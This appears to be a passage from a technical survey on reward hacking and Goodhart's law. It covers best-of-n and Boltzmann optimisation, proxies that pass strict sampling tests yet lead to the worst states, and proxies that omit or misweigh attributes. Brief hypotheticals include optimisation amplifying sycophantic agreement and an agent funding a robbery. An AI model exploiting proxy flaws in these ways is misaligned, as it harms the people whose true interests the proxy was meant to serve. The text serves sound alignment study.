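Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish four paths for expected true value: a steady rise, a rise then a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall then a recovery. The sign of the covariance determines whether expected true value is rising or falling at each k, and the covariance is zero at a smooth peak or trough.

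True value is guaranteed to rise steadily if the average true value among states with a given score never falls as the score increases. For two states drawn independently from p_k, the covariance of true value and score is half the expected product of their differences in true value and in score. When the condition on average true value holds, the higher-scoring state is on average at least as good, so the expected product cannot be negative for any k. The proxy may still be wrong about every state. Wahi's example is a proxy that overstates true value by the same constant everywhere, which ranks the states perfectly.

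True value falls immediately in the junction example with a uniform start. The covariance there is −0.01, and expected true value drops from 0.5 at k = 0 to 0.26 at k = 10. Both f and g are the same as in the example with the rare crash. If the other three states share the remaining probability equally, true value rises at first only when the crash's starting probability is below 0.19.

True value can recover after a fall only if some good states score higher than the bad ones. Suppose the junction had a fifth state that was as good as aa, scored 1.1 and started with a probability of one in a million. From the uniform start, true value would fall as probability moved to the crash, then climb to 0.9 as probability moved to the fifth state. The covariance would be negative during the fall and positive during the recovery. An early fall therefore doesn't prove that the end point is bad.

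With the rare crash instead, adding this fifth state makes the path turn twice. Expected true value rises to about 0.82, falls to about 0.09 near k = 63 and then climbs to 0.9. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the path turns at most once for a class of methods that includes best-of-n and Boltzmann weighting, but this example shows that the theorem does not hold for every true value function. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful result for best-of-n. The path can turn no more often than the average true value at each rank does, going from the lowest proxy score to the highest. If that average rises once and then falls, the path has at most one peak, but if the average turns more often, the path can too.

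### Why good early results do not reveal the end point

Making the crash rarer improves the early results without changing the end point. If the crash starts with a probability of one in a million and the other three states share the rest, expected true value climbs to 0.8998 near k = 40, close to the maximum of 0.9, while the crash's probability is still below 0.0002. But the crash becomes more likely than aa at k ≈ 127, and true value still tends to zero. Someone who tested this proxy only up to k = 40 would have seen steady improvement, and the results would have been more reassuring than if the crash had been more common.

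Shapira and colleagues have a formula for the total change at any k, which helps to explain this:

E_k[f] − E_0[f] = Cov_p(f, exp(k g))/Z(k).

The covariance here is between f and exp(k g), instead of g, under the starting distribution. As k grows, a few rare outputs with very high scores can dominate it and reverse its sign. For best-of-n, the corresponding change is n times the covariance of f with Uⁿ⁻¹, where U is an output's rank by score, scaled from 0 to 1 (assuming no ties).

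Suppose half of a model's answers to a question agree with the user's mistake and half correct it. The corrections all score 0.5. Of the agreeing answers, 99% score 0.4 and 1% score 1.0, so on average they score lower than the corrections. Boltzmann weighting first reduces the share of agreeing answers, to about 42% at k = 5. The share returns to 50% near k = 8 and exceeds 99% at k = 20. A test at k = 5 would suggest that training was fixing the problem.

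Shapira and colleagues also note that the change in such a trait is proportional to the starting probability of having it times the probability of not having it. They conclude that optimisation has little to amplify in a model that nearly always answers the same way, whatever the user believes. This holds at a fixed k, but the junction shows that stronger optimisation can overcome a small starting probability.

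For best-of-n, Gui and colleagues put a limit on what early results can show. Take two cases in which the average true value is the same at every rank, except in the top fraction δ of the ranking. If true value lies between 0 and 1, the expected true values after n draws differ by at most

1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ nδ.

When δ is one in a million, the two cases differ by at most 0.001 for any n up to 1,000. But with many millions of draws, nearly every selected output comes from that top slice. The bound holds whatever the slice contains, so one case may end at the best outcome and the other at the worst.

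Therefore, no test up to a fixed number of draws can rule out a later fall. Gui and colleagues prove this for falls back to the starting average. In one of their simulations, true value was still rising at 512 draws, the most they tried, although in theory it must eventually return to its starting average. They advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of draws tested, and recommend directly examining the true value of the highest-scoring outputs.

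## Proxies that agree with true value almost everywhere

Cross and colleagues prove that a proxy can pass a very strict check and still lead to the worst state when it is optimised without limit. The check compares the proxy with true value on a large sample of states and rejects it if the two disagree too often.

### The exact definition

Choose a level η that is at least the infimum of f but below its supremum. A proxy g is η-catastrophic for f if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution p that gives each part of X some probability,

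lim sup (as k → ∞) E_k[f] ≤ η.

So for any level above η, expected true value eventually drops below that level and stays there. A catastrophic proxy meets the condition with η equal to the infimum of f. Expected true value then converges to the infimum, because it cannot go lower.

An optimiser may go straight to any top-scoring state, so every top-scoring state of an η-catastrophic proxy must have a true value of η or less. The converse also holds on a finite set, because every optimiser ends up on the top-scoring states.

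This makes the definition demanding, so it leaves out many dangerous proxies. If the junction proxy gave aa the same score as the crash, Boltzmann weighting from a uniform start would still end in a crash half the time, but the proxy would not be η-catastrophic for any η, because aa has the highest true value. When a proxy does meet the definition, choosing a different optimiser or a safer starting distribution cannot prevent the bad outcome.

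Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that the worst possible value is the wrong reference point. They say that a capable agent that drives value to its minimum is malicious, whereas the usual worry is about an agent that does terrible damage as a by-product of pursuing some other goal. They instead use the value people would get with no agent and the much lower value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Setting η at the lower value can serve a similar purpose. A catastrophic proxy is also η-catastrophic for every higher η, so a proof that catastrophic proxies exist also covers the milder cases. The objection is stronger against the claim that a misspecified proxy would typically lead to the worst state.

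### Finite worlds

Let X have N states, and let the true value f and the proxy g range from 0 to 1 on a shared scale, where 1 is the best imaginable outcome. A proxy passes the test if it differs from f on at most a fraction β of the states.

**Theorem (no perfect states).** If f is not constant and no state has true value 1, a catastrophic proxy passes the test exactly when β ≥ 1/N.

If β is below 1/N, g cannot differ from f at even one state, so g equals f. Optimising g then leads to the best states, so g is not catastrophic for f. If β is at least 1/N, let y be a state with the lowest true value, and let g equal 1 at y and f everywhere else. Every other state scores below 1, so every optimiser ends up at y.

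The junction proxy is this construction with N = 4. With 20 two-way switches there would be 1,048,576 states, and a catastrophic proxy could be exactly right on more than 99.9999% of them. Checking 10,000 states at random would have about a 1% chance of finding the error.

Perfect states make the proxy's task harder. Write N₁ for the number of states with true value 1.

**Theorem (with perfect states).** If f takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy passes the test exactly when β ≥ (N₁ + 1)/N.

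Suppose g is catastrophic. No score exceeds 1, so if g gave some perfect state its correct score of 1, that state would be among the top-scoring ones and an optimiser could pick it. Therefore g must score every perfect state incorrectly.

The proxy g must be wrong about at least one imperfect state as well as the N₁ perfect states. Its top-scoring states must all have the lowest true value, m, so they are imperfect. If g were wrong only about the perfect states, it would score these top states correctly, at m, and no state could score above m. Since g would also be right about every other imperfect state, and no true value is below m, all the imperfect states would have true value m. That would leave f with only two values, m and 1, which contradicts the assumption. So g needs at least N₁ + 1 errors.

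That number is also enough, because we can set g to 0 on all the perfect states and to 1 on one of the worst states, and leave it unchanged on every other state.

The protection is limited because it comes from ties. Suppose 99 states are perfect and the proxy wrongly gives the one worst state the same score of 1. Boltzmann weighting from a uniform start ends at the worst state with probability 1%, but an optimiser that breaks the tie in that state's favour ends there every time. The protection also depends on the cap. If the proxy could give the worst state a score of 2, a single error would again be enough to move all the probability there, however many perfect states there were.

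### Continuous worlds

Now let X = [0,1]^n. Both f and g must be continuous and take every value from 0 to 1, which fixes their scales. Testers draw states from a probability density of their choice, and tolerate errors up to α. A proxy passes if

probability that |g(x) − f(x)| > α is less than β.

**Theorem (continuous worlds).** For every such f, every sampling density, and every α and β between 0 and 1, some catastrophic proxy passes the test.

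To construct such a proxy, first pick a state b with f(b) = 0, and let λ be the smaller of α/2 and 1/4. Let f̄ be f with values below λ raised to λ and values above 1 − λ lowered to 1 − λ. Then f̄ differs from f by at most λ, which is within the tolerance.

Next, add a narrow cone that rises to 1 at b. At distance r from b, for r less than a small radius δ, set

g(x) = (1 − r/δ) + (r/δ) f̄(x′),

where x′ is the point at distance δ from b in the same direction as x. This equals 1 at b and joins f̄ smoothly enough at the edge of the cone to keep g continuous. Because the clamp has lowered every other peak to 1 − λ at most, b is the only state that scores 1.

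The upward cone may have covered the only state where f was 0, so a second cone of the same radius goes down to 0 at some other state a. With both cones, g still takes every value from 0 to 1. The radius must be small enough that the cones don't overlap and each cone touches only the sides of the cube that contain its centre.

Finally, we make δ small enough for the proxy to pass. The proxy can be wrong by more than α only inside the two cones. As δ tends to zero, each cone shrinks to a single point, which has probability zero under a density. The probability of the cones therefore also tends to zero, and it falls below β once δ is small enough.

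The proxy is also catastrophic. Outside any small ball around b, its score stays below 1 by a fixed margin, so every optimiser moves all the probability into the ball as k grows. Since f is continuous and f(b) = 0, we can choose a ball small enough to keep f as close to 0 as we like throughout it.

In the finite world, perfect states gave some protection because the proxy had to misvalue all of them. Here the proxy also misvalues all of them, but only by λ, and the test does not count errors that small.

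For example, let f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1, with uniform sampling, α = 0.1 and β = 0.01. The upward cone is at 0 and the downward cone is at 0.5, each with radius 0.003. Together they cover 0.9% of the interval, so the proxy passes. A hundred random samples would all miss the upward cone about three times in four. Yet starting from the uniform distribution, Boltzmann weighting puts most of the probability inside that cone once k exceeds about 159.

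In high dimensions, the cones can be wide and still take up very little volume. In a ten-dimensional unit cube, a ball of radius 0.1 spans a fifth of the range in every direction but fills only about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the volume.

### A spike in a maze

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) includes an experiment with a similar proxy. In a simulated maze, a point mass has to get round a wall to reach a goal. The proxy, called Mirage, matches the true reward except near one distant state on the opposite side of the wall from the point mass, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal.

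The paper measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring differences that cannot affect which behaviour is best. The measured distance depends on which movements the testers sample. The table compares Mirage with a reward learned from preferences between trajectories.

| | Mirage | Learned from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from true reward, random movement | 0.017 | 0.069 |
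| Distance, expert movement | 0.00005 | 0.100 |
| Distance, mixture of the two | 0.397 | 0.057 |
| True return after training on this reward | −30.4 | −5.57 |

Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.19. Under both random and expert movement, Mirage therefore looked closer to the true reward than a reward that was almost as good to train on as the true one. Neither kind of movement visited the false target much, because random movement seldom got round the wall and the expert went straight to the goal. The mixture exposed Mirage because it often got round the wall and then wandered. Broader sampling can catch a spike of a given width, but the theorem guarantees that a narrower one would still go undetected.

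### Agreement at every state

Suppose instead that f and g never differ by more than e, at any state. Let x* be the best state by true value and y the state with the highest proxy score. Then

f(y) ≥ g(y) − e ≥ g(x*) − e ≥ f(x*) − 2e.

The first and last steps use the bound on the error, and the middle step holds because y has the highest score. Choosing y therefore loses at most 2e of true value. The same steps, applied to expectations, show that the limit of E_k[f] is at least sup f − 2e for every optimiser, even if no best state exists.

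True value is also safe along the way. The expected proxy score never falls as k grows, so

E_k[f] ≥ E_k[g] − e ≥ E_0[g] − e ≥ E_0[f] − 2e.

At no point can optimisation leave people more than 2e worse off than they were at the start.

The factor of 2 is necessary. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), which studies planning with learned models, gives an example with two actions whose true rewards are 2β and 0, where β here is a positive number. The model scores both at β, so each error is β. If the optimiser breaks the tie by choosing the second action, it loses 2β.

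In that example, the loss of 2e is the whole gap between the best and worst actions. The bound rules out the worst state only if 2e is smaller than the range of true value over the feasible set. *STARC* (2023) makes the related criticism that the distance used in the maze experiment can be small without limiting what matters, which is how much reward one might lose relative to how much was available.

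A finite sample cannot guarantee that the error is small everywhere without further knowledge of f and g. Changing g in one tiny region can raise the largest error over the whole set from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and the sample may miss that region.

In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) show that guaranteeing a small error at every input can take an impractical number of samples, even when the unknown function is a ReLU network (one built from flat or linear pieces) of known size. With 15 input variables, seven layers and weights of size at most 2, guaranteeing an error below 1/1024 everywhere takes more samples than the estimated number of atoms in the universe, even if each sample is chosen using the results of earlier ones. Guaranteeing a small average error is far easier, because the number of samples needed grows only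 polynomially with the number of input variables. In an example with one input variable, a network trained on 1,000 samples had an average error of 0.0028 but a largest error of 0.19.

These are worst-case results for a rich class of functions, so they don't rule out the guarantee in general. Berner and colleagues point out that m samples exactly determine a one-variable polynomial of degree less than m. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) finds a similar exception for agents that act optimally for their own reward. If that reward and the human's are both weighted sums of the same known features, a short test can verify that the agent's behaviour is optimal under the human's reward in every state.

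If the proxy and the true value are both linear in the same m features, agreement at m states with linearly independent feature vectors fixes all the weights, so the two agree everywhere. A proxy that matches true value at almost every state could still have a spike elsewhere only if one of the features was itself a spike. The remaining difficulty is knowing that the list of features is right.

### Limits on steepness

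We might know something weaker, a limit on how steeply f and g can change. A function has a Lipschitz bound L if its value never changes by more than L per unit of distance. If f and g both have this bound, their difference changes by at most 2L per unit of distance, so a large error at one state means the errors at nearby states are also fairly large.

Suppose the error at some state is α + t. It then exceeds α at every state less than t/(2L) away. On the interval from 0 to 1, these states cover a length of at least t/(2L), even if the state is at an end. If the proxy passes the test with uniform sampling, this length must be below β, so

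largest error anywhere < α + 2Lβ.

With L = 1 and β = 0.01, the error can exceed the tolerance by at most 0.02, and the 2e bound then applies. The proxy built above for f(x) = x can exceed this limit only because its upward cone has a slope of over 300.

The appendix to *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves a related result for sequences of decisions. As the measured distance between two Lipschitz rewards tends to zero, so does the loss from optimising the wrong one. The result requires that the samples used to measure the distance cover every region with at least some minimum density, and that the optimal behaviours do not concentrate on single points.

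The β needed for the guarantee shrinks quickly as the dimension n increases. The worst position for the error is a corner of the cube, where the cube contains only a 2⁻ⁿ share of the surrounding ball. With L = 1, β = 0.05 is enough to keep the excess error below 0.1 in one dimension, but in ten dimensions this argument requires β to be about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

A gentle slope doesn't rule out catastrophe at less extreme values of β. In a ten-dimensional cube, for example, true value could be 0 at the centre, rise steadily to 1 at distance 0.5 and stay at 1 beyond that. The proxy could score 1 at the centre, fall to 0.95 at distance 0.5 and stay there apart from a dip to 0 at one corner. Neither function changes by more than 2 per unit of distance, and they differ by more than 0.1 on less than 0.3% of the cube. Yet the proxy is highest only at the centre, where true value is lowest.

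Low Lipschitz bounds are also hard to impose on modern neural networks. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 145 million parameters. A model with a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unrestricted model. When they loosened the restriction enough to match the unrestricted model, the bound they could prove was 10²⁶⁴. The true Lipschitz constant may be far lower, because exact constants are hard to compute and the activity inside the model was far from the worst case, but a guarantee has to rely on a bound that can be proved.

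The bound must also hold for true value, and no training method can make it hold. At a railway junction, for example, a difference of a few centimetres in the position of a switch may determine whether a train passes safely or derails.

### What the continuous theorem assumes

Continuity of the proxy makes the theorem harder to prove. A discontinuous proxy could be wrong at a single point and still pass any test that samples from a density, but Boltzmann weighting would give that point no probability. A continuous proxy needs a cone with some width, so Boltzmann weighting can put probability on it.

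The proof uses the continuity of f to ensure that states near b are almost as bad as b. If f were 0 at b but at least 0.5 everywhere else, Boltzmann weighting on the same proxy would still concentrate probability around b, but every state there except b would have a true value of at least 0.5.

Sampling from a density matters because it gives b no probability. If testers knew the unique worst state, b, and always checked it, no passing proxy could be fully catastrophic. Cross and colleagues note that η-catastrophic proxies would still pass for every η above 0, since the cone can be placed right beside b. Judging the proxy's highest-scoring states directly would help more, but only if the search for those states could find whatever a later, stronger optimiser could.

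The assumption of unlimited power does the most work. Suppose testers sample from the starting distribution p. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, Boltzmann weighting multiplies the probability of any state by at most exp(k). The states with errors above α started with a probability below β, so

E_k[f] ≥ E_k[g] − α − β exp(k).

If β is one in a million, the last term is about 0.00015 at k = 5, and the test gives a useful guarantee. The term passes 1 near k = 14, and from there the guarantee rules nothing out. So for any fixed k a strict enough test works, but no single test works for every k.

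Some loss of protection of this kind is unavoidable. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) considers learners who know only that a reward's average squared error is ε. For every learner, some true reward forces a loss of at least the order of √(Cε), where C reflects how far the optimised behaviour may move away from the data. An error of size h confined to a region with probability v shows why. Its average squared error is h²v, and moving all the probability into the region corresponds to C = 1/v, so √(Cε) is h, however small v is.

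The theorem shows only that at least one catastrophic proxy passes each test. Cross and colleagues describe their construction as not particularly natural, and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. How often training would produce a catastrophic proxy depends on which proxies training favours, and the theorem makes no assumption about that.

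## Proxies that omit or misweigh what people value

Cross and colleagues designed their cone to get past a test. Most proxies in use are flawed in simpler ways, by leaving out something people value, as exam marks leave out pupils' health, or by giving it the wrong weight.

### A model with several attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe each state by a list of numbers, s₁ to sₙ, one for each attribute that people care about. True value f and a cost function C are both continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so increasing one attribute while holding the others fixed raises both. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Each attribute sᵢ has a lower bound bᵢ.

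The proxy g depends on only some of the attributes and is continuous and strictly increasing in those. The rest are "unmentioned". The model has no probabilities. The optimiser moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states, and we know nothing else about the path except that the proxy score approaches its highest feasible value.

The paper's example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being.

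Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none can fall below zero. If the optimiser raises revenue and engagement together at the expense of the other two, true value rises from 16 to 20, when all four attributes are 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a similar rise and fall, and find that true value ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

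**Theorem (unmentioned attributes).** If the path converges to a state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there.

Suppose instead that the path converges to a state where some unmentioned attribute is above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly leaves the proxy score unchanged but brings C strictly below zero. Since C is continuous, a mentioned attribute can then be raised a little, which increases the proxy score. The original state therefore didn't have the highest score, so the path cannot have converged to it.

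The same argument works without a path. If the feasible set is closed and bounded, top-scoring states exist, and all of them have the unmentioned attributes at their floors. Boltzmann weighting, like any other optimiser, moves probability towards those states, so the expected level of each unmentioned attribute tends to its floor.

Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, had already warned that an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Under the theorem's assumptions this always happens, because every attribute uses up resources, so cutting one that the proxy omits frees resources for those it includes. A referee for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, wrote that the result depends heavily on the assumptions of strict increase.

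Attributes often support each other instead. Suppose the highest average mark a school can reach is 60 + 8h − h², where h is its pupils' weekly hours of play, from 0 to 10. A school that cares only about marks will choose four hours of play, which allows an average of 76. Cutting play further would lower marks, so play stays well above zero even though the proxy omits it.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* replies to Russell's remark with a different doubt. Pushing the variables that a goal mentions to unusual values probably makes the other variables unusual too, but this is less clear if the goal only requires the mentioned variables to take plausible values.

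### When true value falls without limit

It may or may not be disastrous for an attribute to be at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition for true value to fall arbitrarily low.

**Theorem (unlimited loss).** Suppose that for every number u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and f(s) ≥ u, with the floors ignored, form a closed and bounded set. Then for every u, every proxy of this kind and every attribute the proxy omits, a low enough floor on that attribute ensures that true value ends at u or below. The converse also holds.

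Neth calls the condition Compactness. Roughly, it means that changing the world in any direction, if taken far enough, becomes impossible or has terrible results.

To see why it leads to unlimited loss, we can fix any u and consider only states with a true value of at least u. These states form a closed and bounded set, so one of them has the highest proxy score among them. Lowering that state's unmentioned attribute and raising a mentioned one increases the score, as before, as long as the floor leaves room. So no state worth u or more can reach the highest feasible score, and a path that approaches that score must eventually stay among states worth less than u.

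Neth's example from the opening section shows this happening when the proxy is happiness alone. True value in that example is happiness x plus beauty y, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. With a floor of zero on beauty, the proxy's optimum has x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of 4.25. With a floor of −10, happiness rises only to 4.32 and true value falls to −5.68. With a floor of −100, true value is about −95.7. As the floor drops, the optimiser gives up more and more beauty for almost no extra happiness, because happiness can never exceed 4.33.

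Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain such bad trades using sensitivity, the true value gained per unit of cost when an attribute rises. Compactness holds if true value and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, raising an attribute always costs at least some minimum amount per unit, and each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since Neth's example violates the minimum-cost condition but still satisfies Compactness. At the example's proxy optimum with a floor of zero, a small amount of resources would produce 19 times as much true value if used for beauty instead of happiness.

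### Neth's objections

Neth points out that the theorem only describes what would happen if a floor were low enough, which real floors may not be. With both floors at zero, the best state is worth 6.64 and the proxy's optimum is worth 4.25. Optimising happiness then leaves someone who starts at (3, 3), with a true value of 6, worse off, but someone who starts at (2, 2), with a true value of 4, better off, even though compactness holds in both cases.

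The gain from (2, 2) is possible because that state uses only 8 of the 20 units of resources available. The optimiser could first raise happiness to 4 without reducing beauty, which would bring true value to 6. It could then trade beauty away until true value fell to 4.25, which would undo most of the gain. Anyone who started with all 20 units in use and some of both attributes would have lost, since every such state is worth more than 4.25.

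Neth's other objection is that Compactness excludes every true value function that is bounded below. If f never falls below some number m, then every state the cost constraint allows is worth at least m. Without floors on the attributes, the set of these states is unbounded, and so not compact, because lowering an attribute always reduces the cost.

Excluding this is odd, because the condition then depends on how people would value states below the floors, which cannot occur. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states in the same order. Compactness then fails, but the optimiser still ends at the same state, which is not the best one.

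The size of the loss depends on the scale, although the order of the states determines whether the end point is worse than the start. On the original scale, the gap between the best state and the proxy's optimum is 36% of the range of true value over the feasible set. On the new scale, it is 2.6%.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions to replace Compactness.

**Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor.

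Actual Balance holds when some attribute the proxy omits starts above its floor, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start.

Optimisation drives every attribute the proxy omits to its floor. If Minimal Balance holds, optimisation therefore misses the best state. If Actual Balance holds, which is a stronger condition, optimisation ends in a worse state than it started from. In the example with happiness and beauty, Minimal Balance holds from any starting state, while Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2).

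Neth compares attributes to people bargaining over fixed resources, where a good settlement would not leave all the unrepresented parties with nothing. This comparison supports Minimal Balance only if attributes have something like claims of their own, and sometimes the best state has none of an attribute. In another of Neth's examples, true value is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x + y can be at most 5. The best state puts everything into y, so maximising the proxy leads to it. *When Goodharting is optimal* argues more generally that some behaviour that looks like a clear case of Goodhart's law is optimal, and lists linear versus diminishing returns among the relevant factors.

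Minimal Balance is much more likely to hold when returns diminish or costs rise. Suppose true value in the example with happiness and beauty is x + cy, where c is the importance of beauty. The first bit of beauty costs a nineteenth as much as the last bit of happiness, so the best state contains some beauty whenever c is above 1/19, or about 0.053. But Minimal Balance can hold even when the loss is small. When c is 0.06, it holds, and the proxy's optimum falls short of the best state by less than 0.001.

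Actual Balance supports a stronger conclusion about harm, but it is also a stronger assumption. It requires the starting state to be better than every state in which a certain attribute is at its minimum. The optimiser ends up in one of those states, so the premise is already close to the conclusion. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Publishing more papers might be worth some loss of significance per paper, but no number of papers could make up for all of them being minimally significant.

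Actual Balance is believable because a single omitted attribute is enough to satisfy it. For example, a relief agency might count only the calories it delivers during a famine. Food variety doesn't satisfy the condition, because plenty of dull food is better than a famine, but food safety probably does if the cheapest food would poison people. The more attributes a proxy leaves out, the more likely it is that one of them is indispensable. The argument is weaker if the law sets a high floor on food safety, or if people start out so badly off that almost any change would help them.

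Neth also defines two measures of loss. The first is the true value lost compared with the best state, which is 2.40 in the example with happiness and beauty. If people could find out the true value function and pursue it instead, it would be worth sacrificing up to that much true value to do so. The second is the loss compared with the starting state, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, from (2, 2).

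### Every attribute, with the wrong weights

The obvious remedy is for the proxy to include everything people care about. Cross and colleagues call g a tradeoff proxy if it is continuous and strictly increasing in all the same attributes as f. Such a proxy can be wrong only about how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another.

Small errors of this kind can be fairly harmless. Suppose again that happiness (x) and beauty (y) each have a minimum of zero. The true value function counts them equally, but the proxy counts happiness w times as much as beauty, so g = wx + y.

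| Weight w on happiness | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 5 | 4.06 | 1.74 | 5.80 |
| 10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |
| Beauty omitted | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Doubling the weight on happiness loses less than 3% of the best true value. At a weight of 19, beauty falls to its floor, the same result as if the proxy left beauty out.

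There is a simple guarantee when f and g are both weighted sums of attributes that cannot fall below zero. For each attribute, divide its weight in the proxy by its true weight, and let R be the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. We can rescale g, without changing which states score highest, so that f ≤ g ≤ R f everywhere. If z is a top-scoring state and v is the best state, then

f(z) ≥ g(z)/R ≥ g(v)/R ≥ f(v)/R.

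The optimiser therefore keeps at least 1/R of the best true value. An omitted attribute has a ratio of zero, so R is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

### The Pareto frontier

If the weights can be wrong by any amount, the worst case depends on the Pareto frontier, which is the set of feasible states, or limits of feasible states, where no attribute can increase without another decreasing.

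**Theorem (tradeoff proxies).** Suppose the set of feasible attribute levels is bounded, and η is below the highest true value. A tradeoff proxy that is η-catastrophic for f exists exactly when some point on the Pareto frontier has a true value of η or less.

One direction has a short proof. A tradeoff proxy has its highest score on the frontier, because at any other point some attribute could increase without any other decreasing, which would raise the score. If the proxy is η-catastrophic, that highest-scoring point must have a true value of η or less, as in the previous section.

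For the other direction, we start with a frontier point s* worth η or less and look for a strictly increasing proxy whose only maximum is s*. The smallest of the differences sᵢ − sᵢ* almost works. It is zero at s* and negative at every other feasible state, since no other feasible state matches or beats s* in every attribute. But it is not strictly increasing, because raising one attribute alone may leave it unchanged.

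The near miss gives the same score to all the points on a surface shaped like the corner of a box, with its tip at s*. Cross and colleagues bend the sides of this corner slightly towards the feasible set, always by less than half the remaining distance to it. The new surface still touches the set only at s*, but now no point on it exceeds another in some attributes while matching it in the rest. A state's proxy score is the amount that must be added equally to every attribute of some point on the surface to reach that state. This score is strictly increasing and continuous, zero at s*, and negative at every other feasible state, so every optimiser ends up at s*.

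In the paper's example, an automated agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its goal covers both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and cheaper ingredients mean more meals but less satisfaction. The frontier is a curve that ends at the point with the most meals and no satisfaction. By the theorem, some proxy that always increases with satisfaction has its maximum at that point.

A proxy that is highest where there is no satisfaction can be quite strange. Suppose the frontier is a quarter circle, with meals m and satisfaction c both between 0 and 1 and m² + c² at most 1. Maximising a weighted sum with any positive weight on satisfaction leaves at least a little of it, because near m = 1, c = 0 the first bit of satisfaction requires giving up almost no meals. Maximising m + c²/4 leaves none. This proxy values extra satisfaction least when customers have least of it, which is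 the opposite of diminishing returns. Weighted sums can still lead very close to m = 1, c = 0. If true value is m + 2c, the best state has a value of 2.24 and that point has a value of 1, while maximising a proxy that counts meals a hundred times as much as satisfaction gives a value of 1.02.

*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a blog post that presents the same results, points out that these two attributes leave out much of what people value. An agent that cared only about meals and satisfaction might fund the robbery of a richer restaurant. The post also suggests letting each attribute represent one person's wellbeing. A tradeoff proxy then gives everyone's interests some weight, but the theorem still allows for the possibility that optimising it ends at an allocation that leaves one person with nothing, if that allocation is on the frontier.

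In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model with a bounded feasible set, omitting attributes always leads to an end point on the frontier. Some tradeoff proxy therefore leads to the same end point, so including every attribute does not improve the worst case. It does help in ordinary cases, because an omitted attribute automatically goes to its floor, while beauty in the table reached its floor only when the weights were wrong by a factor of 19.

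### What the shape of the feasible set decides

Because the restaurant's frontier is curved, small errors in a proxy's weights have little effect. When true value is m + 2c, a proxy that weights meals and satisfaction equally reaches a true value of 2.12, and changing either weight by 1% barely changes that result. If the frontier were instead straight, with m + c at most 1, the best state would have only satisfaction and be worth 2. A proxy that weights satisfaction slightly more than meals would select that state, but one that weights meals 1% more than satisfaction would select the state with only meals, which is worth 1.

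Errors in the weights do no harm if each attribute can reach its maximum regardless of the others. The frontier is then a single point where every attribute is at its maximum, and every tradeoff proxy leads there. Cross and colleagues call regions that rule out even partly catastrophic proxies "sturdy" and consider them unnatural.

Whether optimisation can end at the worst feasible state depends on which low-value states are feasible. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, any attribute can be lowered to its floor without changing the others, so the worst state has every attribute at its floor. Optimising a proxy that rewards at least one thing of value will raise that thing if there are any resources to spend, so it will not end there. The end point can still be very poor. If true value were 0.01x + y in the example with happiness and beauty, optimising happiness alone would end at a true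 value of 0.04, when 4.25 was possible.

The optimiser does end at the worst state if the proxy rewards something that has no value of its own. People might choose such a proxy because it correlates with something they value. Neth notes that the theorem on unmentioned attributes still applies, since it requires only the proxy, not true value, to be strictly increasing in the mentioned attributes. If people cared only about happiness and used beauty as the proxy, the optimiser would end with beauty at 4.25 and happiness at zero, its lowest level.

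A tradeoff proxy rewards only things of value, so it can be fully catastrophic only on an unusual feasible set. Cross and colleagues prove that suitable f and g exist exactly when some point of the set (or its edge) is neither above nor below any other point, where "above" means at least as high in every attribute and higher in at least one. They illustrate this with a rhombus. In a rhombus with corners (0, 4), (2.5, 2.5), (4, 0) and (1.5, 1.5), moving from (4, 0) to any other point lowers the first attribute and raises the second.

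Let true value be the first attribute plus three times the second, and let the proxy swap these weights.

| Corner | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 12 | 4 |
| (2.5, 2.5) | 10 | 10 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 6 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 12 |

The proxy's only maximum is the worst state in the rhombus, even though it gives positive weight to everything people value.

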